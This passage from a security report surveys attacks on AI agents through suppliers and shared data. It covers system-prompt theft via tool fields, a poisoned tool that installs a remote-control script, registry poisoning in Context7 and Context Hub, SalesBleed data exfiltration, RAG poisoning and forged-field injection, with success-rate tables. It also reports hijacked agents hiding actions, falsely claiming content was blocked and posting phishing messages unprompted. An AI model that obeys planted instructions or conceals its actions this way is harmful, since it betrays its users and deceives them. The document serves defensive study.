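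Xie Yuchong of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Luo Mingyu of Fudan University and colleagues tested what a hostile tool can do to six coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot. 凤凰网's *Claude Code被轻易攻破，仅需一个假工具* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes their two-stage attack. In the first stage, the researchers obtained the agent's standing instructions. Models now mostly refuse direct requests for these, but a model has to fill in a tool's input fields to call it. When the researchers labelled a field as the place for those instructions, the model often filled it in. Their method recovered the most complete text in 18 of the 25 combinations of agent and model they tried. The recovered text scored between 0.891 and 0.958 for similarity in meaning to the reference instructions, and none of nine older methods reached 0.70.

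In the second stage, the researchers wrote a tool description in the same style as the stolen instructions, presenting the tool as a setup step required before any other work. When a user asked for something harmless, such as a simple game, the agent called the tool first. The tool returned a message that setup was incomplete, along with a command to finish it. The agent ran the command, which downloaded and ran a script that gave the researchers control of the computer. The attack worked on the older versions of all six agents.

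The study assumed that users had already installed the hostile tool. A real attacker would first have to get them to install it, unless the attacker breached a supplier whose tool was already installed. That attacker would also control both the tool's description and its answers. The study's attack used both, since the answer made sense only because the description had prepared the model for it. The first stage of the attack also makes the Alibaba text more worrying. The researchers used an agent's instructions and tool list to tailor their attack, so a supplier that collects them holds data worth stealing.

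The supplier's code history should show who changed a tool's description and when. A customer can also keep its own evidence by saving a copy of the tool list each time it connects. This is more practical than saving every record, because a tool's description should change only when the tool does. A hash of the description would at least show that it had changed.

### Posting to a shared registry: Context7

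Some context sources accept content from the public. For example, coding agents need current documentation for the software libraries they use, and several services collect it from volunteers and the libraries' owners. An attacker can register with one of these services and submit a page. The service then distributes the page under its own name, over its own secure connection, to any agent that looks up that library.

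Context7, which the company Upstash runs, is among the most popular of these services. It supplies documentation through an MCP server to agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* gives its reach as around 50,000 stars on GitHub, where users mark projects they like, and more than 8 million downloads. (Automated systems download the same package again and again, so the number of users is certainly much lower.)

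Context7, which supplies library documentation to AI agents, let library owners write advice for agents in a section called "Custom Rules", such as which version of a function to prefer. It passed these rules unchanged to every agent that requested the library's documentation. Researchers at the security company Noma found that anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and put hostile instructions in its rules. They also warned that an attacker could manipulate the popularity rankings and trust scores meant to help users tell good libraries from bad ones.

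Noma demonstrated the attack with a poisoned library of its own. When a developer's agent made a routine request for the library's documentation, it also received the rules. The agent followed them using the developer's permissions. It searched the computer for files where developers keep passwords and keys, sent their contents to a repository the researchers controlled, and then deleted local files as a supposed clean-up.

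Noma reported the flaw to Upstash on 18 February 2026. Upstash started work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that cleans the rules before agents receive them and adds other safeguards. The flaw was made public in March. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited it in a real attack. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the cleaning works. Because Custom Rules exist to give agents instructions, Upstash can't simply strip instructions out, and its filter has to separate good instructions from bad ones.

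The flaw received an official number, CVE-2026-75130, only on 18 August, six months after the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions of Context7 up to 2.1.2. The security company VulnCheck scored the flaw's severity at 6.4 out of 10, or "medium", whereas Infosecurity Magazine called it critical. The components of the score help to explain the difference. VulnCheck rated the harm to Context7 itself as none and the harm to other systems as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. This fits context poisoning through a supplier, which harms the supplier's customers while the supplier keeps operating normally. VulnCheck's advisory, *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, files the flaw under a category for input that reaches a language model's prompt without proper cleaning. A security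 team that prioritises its work by severity score might delay fixing such a flaw.

### Posting to a shared registry: Context Hub

Context Hub is a similar service, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced as something like Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, but for coding agents. Contributors submit documents through GitHub, the project's maintainers accept them, and agents fetch them through an MCP server. In March 2026, Shmueli tested what a poisoned document would do once it was in the collection (*"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*).

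Shmueli wrote two guides, one for connecting bank accounts with Plaid and one for taking payments with Stripe, and included a nonexistent package in the installation steps and code examples of each. Shmueli also wrote in the guides that the agent should add the package to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent Claude Code reads whenever it works on a project. Shmueli never uploaded the guides. Instead, a local copy of Context Hub's server delivered them in the same form as the real service would have.

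The agent was Claude Code, running three Anthropic models of increasing size (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Shmueli ran each model ten times per guide at each of four levels of reasoning effort, for 240 runs in all. After each run, a script searched the project's files for the fake package. The table shows the share of each model's 40 runs per guide in which the script found the package, with the Plaid guide first and the Stripe guide second.

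| Model | Put the fake package in the project's code or list of packages | Put it in CLAUDE.md | Warned the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 100% / 100% | 88% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| Sonnet | 53% / 35% | 58% / 58% | 48% / 48% |
| Opus | 0% / 0% | 0% / 38% | 75% / 23% |

If the package had been real and malicious, its code would have run on the developer's computer as soon as the developer installed the project's packages. Most people install packages without reading the list, and Haiku gave the developer no reason to check it.

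In some runs, Sonnet warned about the package and added it anyway, so a warning does not mean the agent left the package out. Opus never changed the code, but it wrote the package into CLAUDE.md in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs. Developers normally share that file with everyone on the project, so colleagues' agents would later read the false requirement. More reasoning did not clearly prevent this. In ten runs at each setting, Opus altered the file once at the lowest effort and six times at the second highest, though with so few runs the difference could be partly luck.

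The figures probably overstate the everyday risk, because the system prompt told the agent to look up the documentation and follow its setup steps, so an agent that did so was obeying its operator. Many developers give instructions like that, but a more cautious prompt might have produced different numbers. Shmueli acknowledges that the two guides also differed in structure, so the contrast between Plaid and Stripe may have little to do with how well the models know each product. The models also date from March 2026 or earlier.

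The test also skipped getting a poisoned guide accepted. Shmueli argues that this would be easy, since maintainers merged documentation, sometimes their own, within hours, while three proposed security fixes sat without review. That is suggestive, but nobody tested it by submitting a poisoned guide. Shmueli also discloses developing LAP, a rival to Context Hub. This conflict of interest matters less for the results, which rest on a simple script and simple counts, than for the remarks about how the project is run.

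An attack through a registry leaves the most visible trace of any route, because the entry publicly shows an account name and, on GitHub, a full history of changes. But new accounts are free, and the public history helps only if someone checks the entry before agents read it.

### Whether criminals have planted content through a supplier

A search of news coverage from June 2026 onwards found no case of an attacker using a breached supplier's records, responses or tool descriptions to plant content for customers' agents. The supplier breaches that companies disclosed that autumn, such as those at WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev (covered by Arghire), fit the older pattern of theft.

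In the closest earlier case, in July 2025, an outsider inserted a prompt into the code of Amazon's Q coding assistant, instructing the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the altered version to customers, then withdrew it and said that no customer's resources had been harmed. The malicious instructions were in a program that customers installed, not in data that an agent looked up while working.

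The other cases are weaker evidence of what criminals do. Researchers found a flaw in Context7, but no one is known to have exploited it before Upstash fixed it. The results for Context Hub and the six coding agents come from tests. Alibaba sent its text deliberately and says it did so for security reasons.

Criminals do plant content for agents in places that are easier to reach. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are building tools for these attacks. Attackers have also targeted shared registries. ClawHub, a public collection of "skills" (add-ons that teach an agent a task), began blocking releases it judged malicious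 after the ClawHavoc malware campaign.

Prompt injection attempts still seem rare on the open web, at least where anyone has counted. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched the headers of 217 million web responses. Headers are technical lines that accompany a page and that visitors don't see. Nearly 8,000 sites sent headers aimed at AI agents, and 30 contained injection attempts. Many agents never read headers, though, so they are an odd place to hide an instruction. The count is weak evidence about the text of pages, and it doesn't cover records behind a supplier's login.

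The closest match to the invoice agent case is an email campaign that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on 22 October 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the senders posed as a cybersecurity firm and sent financial controllers invoices for about $88,000, with forged reply chains and a discount that was about to expire. The emails also contained invisible text for any agent that might read the inbox. Because the emails came from an unknown sender, a cautious finance department would check the invoice against the CRM. If the attackers had held a token that could edit the CRM, they could have made that check succeed.

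The lack of reported cases should reassure a company only a little, because a payment to the wrong account looks like ordinary invoice fraud. Few investigators so far have had reason to trace such a payment back to a compromised supplier.

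## Instructions hidden in supplied data

Once a poisoned record is in a supplier's system, an agent still has to read it and act on it for the attack to work. Suppose an attacker has used a stolen token to add a line to the parts maker's notes in the manufacturer's CRM. According to this line, a new audit rule requires the agent to email a list of unpaid invoices to an outside address before it schedules a payment.

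### From a CRM note to a tool call

The note has no effect until a task involves the record. When an employee asks the agent to process the parts maker's latest invoice, the agent's software requests the record through the connector, and the CRM returns every field, including the note.

The software then adds the record to the context, where nothing firmly separates it from the agent's standing instructions and the employee's request. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to this step. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US standards agency NIST.)

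The model works out its next step from everything in that input. In the note, a request that seems to be part of the job probably works better than an instruction to abandon the invoice. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that their strongest attacking model was better than the others at making an unwanted action look necessary for the user's task. An audit email before a payment fits that description. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traces every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion", roughly meaning that the agent is wrong about whose instructions it is following.

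To send the email, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the values to give it. The agent's software carries out the call with the agent's permissions, so the email system receives an ordinary request from an approved account. Its log will show that the agent sent the message, but probably not that a CRM note prompted it. The model then schedules the payment and reports to the employee that the invoice is done. If the note also included an instruction not to mention the email, the employee may never find out about it.

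### SalesBleed

On 24 September 2026 the security company Zenity published an attack of this kind on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with CRM records, and named the weaknesses SalesBleed. The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that saves submissions to a form on a company's public website as leads, which are records of possible customers. Poireault reports that an outsider could put hidden instructions in the form without logging in. The lead then stayed in the CRM until an employee asked Agentforce to process it.

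The agent read the planted text as part of its task and looked up other records. 三村 (2026) notes in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese account, that the agent in Zenity's test could read customer accounts as well as leads. The agent collected details such as company names and deal sizes, put them into the web address of an image and returned the image to the employee's screen. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking.

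Salesforce had a control called Trusted URLs that should have blocked images and links from unapproved domains. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it mishandled some domain endings and character sequences, which let the researchers bypass it. After the data had left, Agentforce could still tell the employee that it had blocked the content. Zenity found that data could also leave through the messaging service Slack, which automatically opens links to build previews. Zenity also got the agent to post phishing messages in Slack threads without asking the employee first or showing who had triggered them.

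Zenity reported this on 1 June. Poireault dates Salesforce's fix for the Trusted URLs bypass to 18 August, and Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. Zenity also confirmed on 20 August that Slack posts now showed who was responsible for them, and on 21 September that such posts needed the user's approval by default. 三村 found no sign in public reports that criminals had used the attack.

These fixes blocked the routes for sending data out of the CRM and required human review of the Slack posts, but they did not stop the model from treating a lead's text as an instruction. Similar attacks had worked before. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) describes one that used the same form a year earlier. Salesforce then blocked output to untrusted addresses, the kind of control SalesBleed later bypassed. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (OECD,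 2026) records another case in April 2026, when Capsule Security extracted data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio through public forms.

In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that it was requiring user confirmation for all standard Agentforce actions to guard against prompt injection. The Slack reply action still didn't require confirmation in mid-2026. Either Salesforce added that action later or the change missed it. Microsoft has had similar trouble. A year after EchoLeak, Simonovich (2026) reported in *ReLeak* three more ways to use an email to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot.

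### How often hidden instructions work

Researchers who publish a single attack usually choose one that works, so their reports don't show how often attacks fail. A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute among its partners, gives a better idea. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models tested. The full paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 participants.

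Each participant saw an agent partway through a harmless task, such as checking email, and could write text into one place in the data. The participant knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of all the models.

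The requirement to hide the attack matters less for an agent that pays invoices overnight, because nobody is reading its replies. If only the harmful action counts, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly doubles to 16%, and the rates for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are between 1% and 3%. However, the organisers switched off the filters that some AI companies run around their models, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn, because few real attackers could see the agent's whole conversation.

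### One success and many attempts

"Hijacked at least once" is a much weaker finding than it may seem, because Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts. Over that many attempts, a model with a hijack rate of only 1 in 4,000 would still have a 95% chance of being hijacked at least once.

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to the competition's rates for illustration only.

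| Model | Success per attempt (p) | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 12% | 73% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 39% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | over 99% |

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some situations are far harder to attack than others. CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each on an agent running a 2024 Claude model. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have succeeded almost without fail. The competition had the same pattern. If Opus 4.5's attempts had been spread evenly over its 37 scenarios, with a 0.5% chance everywhere, about seven scenarios would have survived. In fact 24 did. (The attempts were not spread evenly, so this is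 only a rough comparison.)

The wording of an injection also affects how often it works. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested varied injections on a very small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ten different injections had a 99.6% chance of at least one success, compared with 93.6% for ten copies of the same text. One phrasing, which claimed that the document's owner required the action, worked half the time, while another, written as an urgent system notice, worked only 4% of the time.

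Attackers also improve by learning from their failures. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model a fixed number of tries. The model succeeded more often when it could see each result and revise its text than when it made the same number of separate attempts.

The competition's averages understate what a prepared attacker can do, because they include thousands of weak attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model and reran them on the same model, at least half worked again. Once an attacker has found one that works, p is closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

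### When a trusted supplier carries the instruction

The SalesBleed attacker could write only to new leads, where a careful company might expect hostile text. An intruder with write access at a supplier can choose a better place, such as the payment policy on the manufacturer's shared drive, where an added line about audit emails would resemble the real instructions around it. The intruder could also add a matching note to the CRM, so that two sources seem to agree. Neither the competition nor Kurakin and colleagues tested whether models follow instructions from a familiar supplier more readily than from an unknown source, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

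A planted instruction can also get repeated chances to work. Antipov points out that the SalesBleed lead stayed in the CRM, so the instruction could take effect on any new request involving it. An intruder with lasting access could rewrite the text after each failure, but failures may attract attention, so a sensible attacker would practise elsewhere first. If the manufacturer uses a commercial agent product, the attacker can buy the same product, fill a tenant with invented records and try hundreds of versions there. The manufacturer would see only the version that worked. The intruder would also know much of what the competition's participants knew, such as which records the agent requests, so it is only partly reassuring here that real attackers see less than those participants did.

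The risk also depends on how many customers' agents read a poisoned record and how similarly they behave. Suppose 200 customers' agents each read the record once, and each has a 1% chance of obeying it. If the agents behave independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one obeys, and two do so on average. If all 200 run the same product with the same instructions and respond identically, the average is still two, but there is a 99% chance that none obey and a 1% chance that all do. Real cases probably fall somewhere in between, but a supplier or insurer should worry more about the second case than the average alone would justify.

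Customers who use different models get only limited protection from that. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on more robust ones. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, also beat Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to reach many customers therefore has good reason to practise on the most robust model available.

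### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model to put its operator's instructions first by rewarding it for resisting known attacks. Wallace and colleagues explain that collections of such attacks are small, so the model learns to resist the attacks in them but remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. CAISI saw this vulnerability in the 2024 Claude model: the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while a new one written for that model worked 81% of the time.

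OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside the model that defends against it. GPT-Red receives the defender's task and may change one tool response or a few unimportant files. It tests drafts of its attack on the defender and submits the best one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender takes the harmful action. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. If it didn't have to finish the task, it could resist every attack by ignoring everything it reads. As the defender improves, GPT-Red has to find new methods, which are then used as training material.

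OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and used earlier versions of this attacker to train each production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". Their training assumes a weaker attacker than one who has breached a supplier. For example, GPT-Red could change part of what a search tool returned but not how the tool worked, while an intruder who controls an MCP server can change both. Training against one altered response may also help against such an intruder, but how much is unclear from the published tests.

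Newer models resist these attacks better on average, but not always. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, attacks succeeded an average of 19.6% of the time across the models tested. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, and only 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Gray Swan has also continued its competition, with rounds up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks carried over from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

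However, people had written those attacks for other models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker that adapts to its target. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and copy from each other's best attempts. The researchers tested it in 100 scenarios, where it tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, it had to make a model that was booking a tutoring session record someone's blood pressure. The table shows how many scenarios the attacker succeeded in when it ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacking model they tried.

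| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 99 |

These numbers are based on scenarios and the competition's rates on individual attempts, so they can't be compared directly. The table shows much stronger resistance in Gemini 4 Argon than in the Gemini Flash models, and very little in three recent open models that companies can download and run themselves. Resistance also depends on which model runs the attack. Gemini 4 Argon withstood nearly all attacks run by weaker models, so a model that looks safe today may look worse once attackers have better models.

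Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless actions, such as recording a blood pressure, to separate a model's ability to ignore outside instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous. The models might have refused something dangerous, but the choice seems right for a company worried about its suppliers. Updating an account number or emailing a list of invoices is routine office work, so a model can't recognise it as an attack from the action alone.

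*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that wrote compliance documents from product specifications containing hidden instructions. On average, the attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% of the time against the much older GPT-4o. Sonnet 5 followed 0% of the hidden orders to override its instructions and 2% of those to leak data. Both rates are below its average, so most of its failures were probably falsifications, in which the hidden text gets the model to write something untrue. GPT-4o failed every falsification trial.

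### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks text before the agent reads it and blocks or flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. It can protect a model that a company cannot retrain. A simpler measure is to add a warning to the agent's instructions, telling it to ignore commands in supplied data. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, such a warning lowered the chance that at least one of ten attack attempts would succeed from 99.6% to 99.4%. A large commercial model would probably follow such a warning more reliably.

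Filters have done badly against attackers who can test them. Kurakin and colleagues report that in 2025 Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, although the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Recent measurements of complete systems are scarcer, because researchers usually switch filters off to study the model. Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test with Google's defences outside the model switched on. Their attacker, running on GLM-5.3, succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each. With the defences off, it succeeded in about 89% of a different set of scenarios. The filters may explain much of the difference, but the scenarios differed and the attacker had 150 attempts in the test without the defences.

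A filter will also flag some of the legitimate instructions in contracts and policies. If an agent read 10,000 records a day and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, employees would have 100 false alarms to check each day, perhaps for months before a real attack. They would be tempted to loosen the filter or exempt approved suppliers, and either change would help an attacker who had compromised one of those suppliers.

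Gray Swan has set up a three-week public bounty that may produce better figures. It pays people to attack agents in the form companies use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic test of its kind so far.

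## False records and forged fields

An attacker who can edit a supplier's data may not need to give the agent any instructions. In the invoice example, the agent followed the user's plan but sent the payment to an account the attacker chose, because the attacker had changed the account number in the CRM. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for a more secure kind of agent, treats this as a separate form of attack.

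Filters for hidden instructions miss a false number because it contains no instruction. The number has the right length and is in the right field, and nothing in the record shows that it belongs to somebody else.

The attacker can also supply an excuse for a discrepancy. In one *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) test case, an agent checks invoices for signs of fraud, such as an IBAN (international bank account number) that differs from the one on file. The test adds a note claiming that reviewers had traced certain mismatches to a bank migration, along with altered guidance that makes the note part of the normal workflow. The note is partly a false record and partly an instruction, since it also tells the agent which alerts to close. A real finance department might write a similar note after a real migration, so a filter would have trouble with it too.

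### How readily models accept false results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions using web search results that another model had rewritten to support a wrong answer. The agents repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time when it was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They repeated invented names and implausible values 36.9% of the time, and unrelated answers, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, 12.6% of the time.

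People give agents tools to find information the model lacks, so relying on a search result isn't a fault in itself. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that a model had already answered correctly without searching. Models switched to the false answer in 56.4% of those cases after receiving plausible false results. For example, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given the altered results. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did somewhat better on a subset of the questions, accepting about half of the plausible false answers and giving up a correct answer 33% to 40% of the time.

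The invoice agent is more vulnerable, because its model was never trained on the parts maker's account number, which is stored in a private CRM. In the tests, agents accepted false results more often for facts that change quickly. The invoice agent has nothing to compare the false number with, so it would probably accept almost any number that looked right.

Some of the models became suspicious. They often made extra tool calls when the results were wrong, and their written reasoning sometimes included the correct answer, but they still passed on the false one and rarely warned the user. Yang, Song and colleagues found that telling agents to verify results reduced the problem for all three kinds of tool they tested. Labelling a search result as unreliable also helped somewhat, but a company that labels its sources would presumably label an approved supplier as reliable until somebody discovered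 the breach.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents given persistently misleading tool results could perform worse than the same agents given no results. People are also more likely to notice an outage than false data.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

When an agent searches a large collection of documents, a false text can affect its answer only under two conditions. The search has to return the text, and the text then has to lead the model to the wrong answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out these conditions and built an attack around them. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering a question with the help of retrieved documents.) The chance of success is roughly the product of two probabilities:

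P(wrong answer) ≈ P(search returns the text) × P(model believes it, given that the search returned it)

The researchers picked a question and a wrong answer, then had GPT-4 write a short passage that supported the answer. They put the question in front of the passage so that the search would rank it highly, because no text resembles a question more closely than the question itself. They added five such texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the search returned five passages each time. The table shows the results of using each half of the text alone, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model.

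| Planted text | Share of returned passages that were planted | How often the model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The well-known 97% figure describes an easy case for the attacker, because nearly everything the model read was planted, leaving little true evidence against the false answer. An early kind of agent that could search several times gave the attacker's answer for 52% to 72% of questions, depending on the question set. The models are also old now.

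Later attacks, including those in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues), needed only one false text per question. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested one false text among genuine passages, using GPT-5-mini and 921 questions. A plain false passage in the style of an encyclopedia appeared in the search results only about 61.5% of the time in three of the four systems. A passage crafted to begin with the question and claim that many older sources were out of date appeared almost every time.

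The table covers only the questions that each system had answered correctly before the attack and for which the false passage reached the model.

| System | Fooled by the plain passage | Fooled by the crafted passage |
|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate between models, each with one passage | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Model that writes programs to compare about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

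The differences between the four systems are large, given that they all used the same model. The last system did best, but it also saw far more genuine text. Its better result may be due to the number of true passages or the way it compared them, and Korn could not separate the two effects. The debate system is hard to judge because it answered only 56.6% of questions correctly even without an attack.

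Real systems cut documents into short passages, which can split a planted text in two, and users rarely word a question exactly as the attacker expected. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that both considerably weaken older attacks. They then trained a small model to write false texts that survive cutting and rewording. This attack succeeded on 88% of questions in one test, against 54% for the best older method, and rewording the questions reduced its success by only 7%. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, found retrieval for medical questions vulnerable across 225 combinations of documents, search methods, questions and planted information. Systems designed to settle conflicts between sources are also vulnerable, and *PURPOSE* (2026) describes an attack aimed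 specifically at them.

### Editing a record that agents already use

Nearly all of this research concerns an outsider who adds a new document and hopes the search will find it. The attack is much easier for someone who can edit an existing record.

The invoice agent finds the parts maker's account number by requesting that company's record from the CRM, not by similarity search, so the first condition is met as soon as the attacker saves the change. The agent does use similarity search for documents on the shared drive, but that search already returns the payment policy when the agent looks up payment terms. Changing "30 days" to "7 days" barely alters the passage's vector, so the passage should keep its ranking. The way the software splits documents also matters little to the attacker, because a few digits are unlikely to fall across two passages.

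Korn's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. In the simplest system, the search returned the plain false passage 61.5% of the time, and the model gave the false answer in 52.1% of those cases, so the attack worked about 32% of the time overall. If the search had always returned the passage and nothing else had changed, the attack would have worked, even without clever wording, about 52% of the time.

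An edit also helps with the second condition because it removes the true version. The model in Korn's tests could read correct passages alongside the false one, but the CRM usually holds only one account number per company, and after the edit that number is wrong. Older copies may survive in documents such as the contract or last year's invoices, and an agent that reads those might notice the conflict. The attacker then has to alter the copies too or plant an excuse like the one about a bank migration.

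### Forged sender, origin and tool-result fields

Some intruders can edit only part of a record. A product that logs sales calls, for example, may have permission to write notes in the CRM but not to change bank details. An attacker with that product's token can still try to get the model to treat a note as something else.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks of this kind. When an agent reads its email, the mail tool returns each message as labelled fields, such as the sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender, while whoever wrote the message controls the body. Punctuation shows where each field ends. An ordinary program follows the punctuation exactly, and if the body contains a quotation mark, the tool marks it as plain text so that no program mistakes it for the end of the field.

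A language model reads the same punctuation as text and infers the structure from how it looks. An attacker can therefore write a message body that resembles the end of one message and the start of another, with a trusted colleague named as the sender. A program would still parse this as one message, but the model may treat it as two and carry on with the user's task, relying on a message the colleague never wrote.

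The researchers used the method against real products in three ways:

- On a shopping site, a fake product review imitated a page button and reused the reference number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent that meant to click for more reviews would buy the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
- In a public discussion of a software fault, a stranger's comment contained what looked like a second comment from one of the project's maintainers, recommending a command. The user had asked the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, so the agent ran it.
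- In a proposed code change, the description contained an imitation of a tool call and its result, showing harmless code. The agent concluded that it had already reviewed the change, and accepted the real, malicious code unread.

The second and third attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Those agents ask the user before running a command, but their explanation of the request repeats the same mistaken reading, so the user is likely to approve it. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying which button.

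The researchers also tested six models from late 2025 for the weakness: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 157 test cases, with questions as simple as who had written the first comment. Attacks with forged fields succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on data in JSON, a common format for labelled fields, and 33.3% to 100% of the time on web pages. The imitation didn't have to be accurate, and forgeries with dollar signs in place of quotation marks still worked on GPT-5.2 38.8% of the time. It mattered more that the forged record looked complete. When the forged fields didn't form a whole record, the success rate fell to between 11.8% and 20.0%.

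Choi and colleagues then tested complete agents running GPT-5.2 in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. They ran 108 attacks with forged fields and 935 with ordinary hidden instructions. With no added defence, the forged fields worked 49.1% of the time and the hidden instructions 0.2%. This gap probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the hidden instructions came from an existing public collection of the kind AI companies train their models to resist, whereas nobody had yet trained a model against the forged fields.

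| Added defence | How it works | Forged-field attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Input filter | Looks for injected instructions in the data | 50.0% |
| Output check | A model judges whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan | The agent plans its steps before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Software adds an unpredictable code to each real field name | 28.7% |
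| Two models without tracking | The model that reads outside data can't call tools | 25.0% |
| Action rules | Software blocks tool calls that break set rules | 22.2% |
| Strict data tracking | Software follows each value from its origin and limits its use | 0% |

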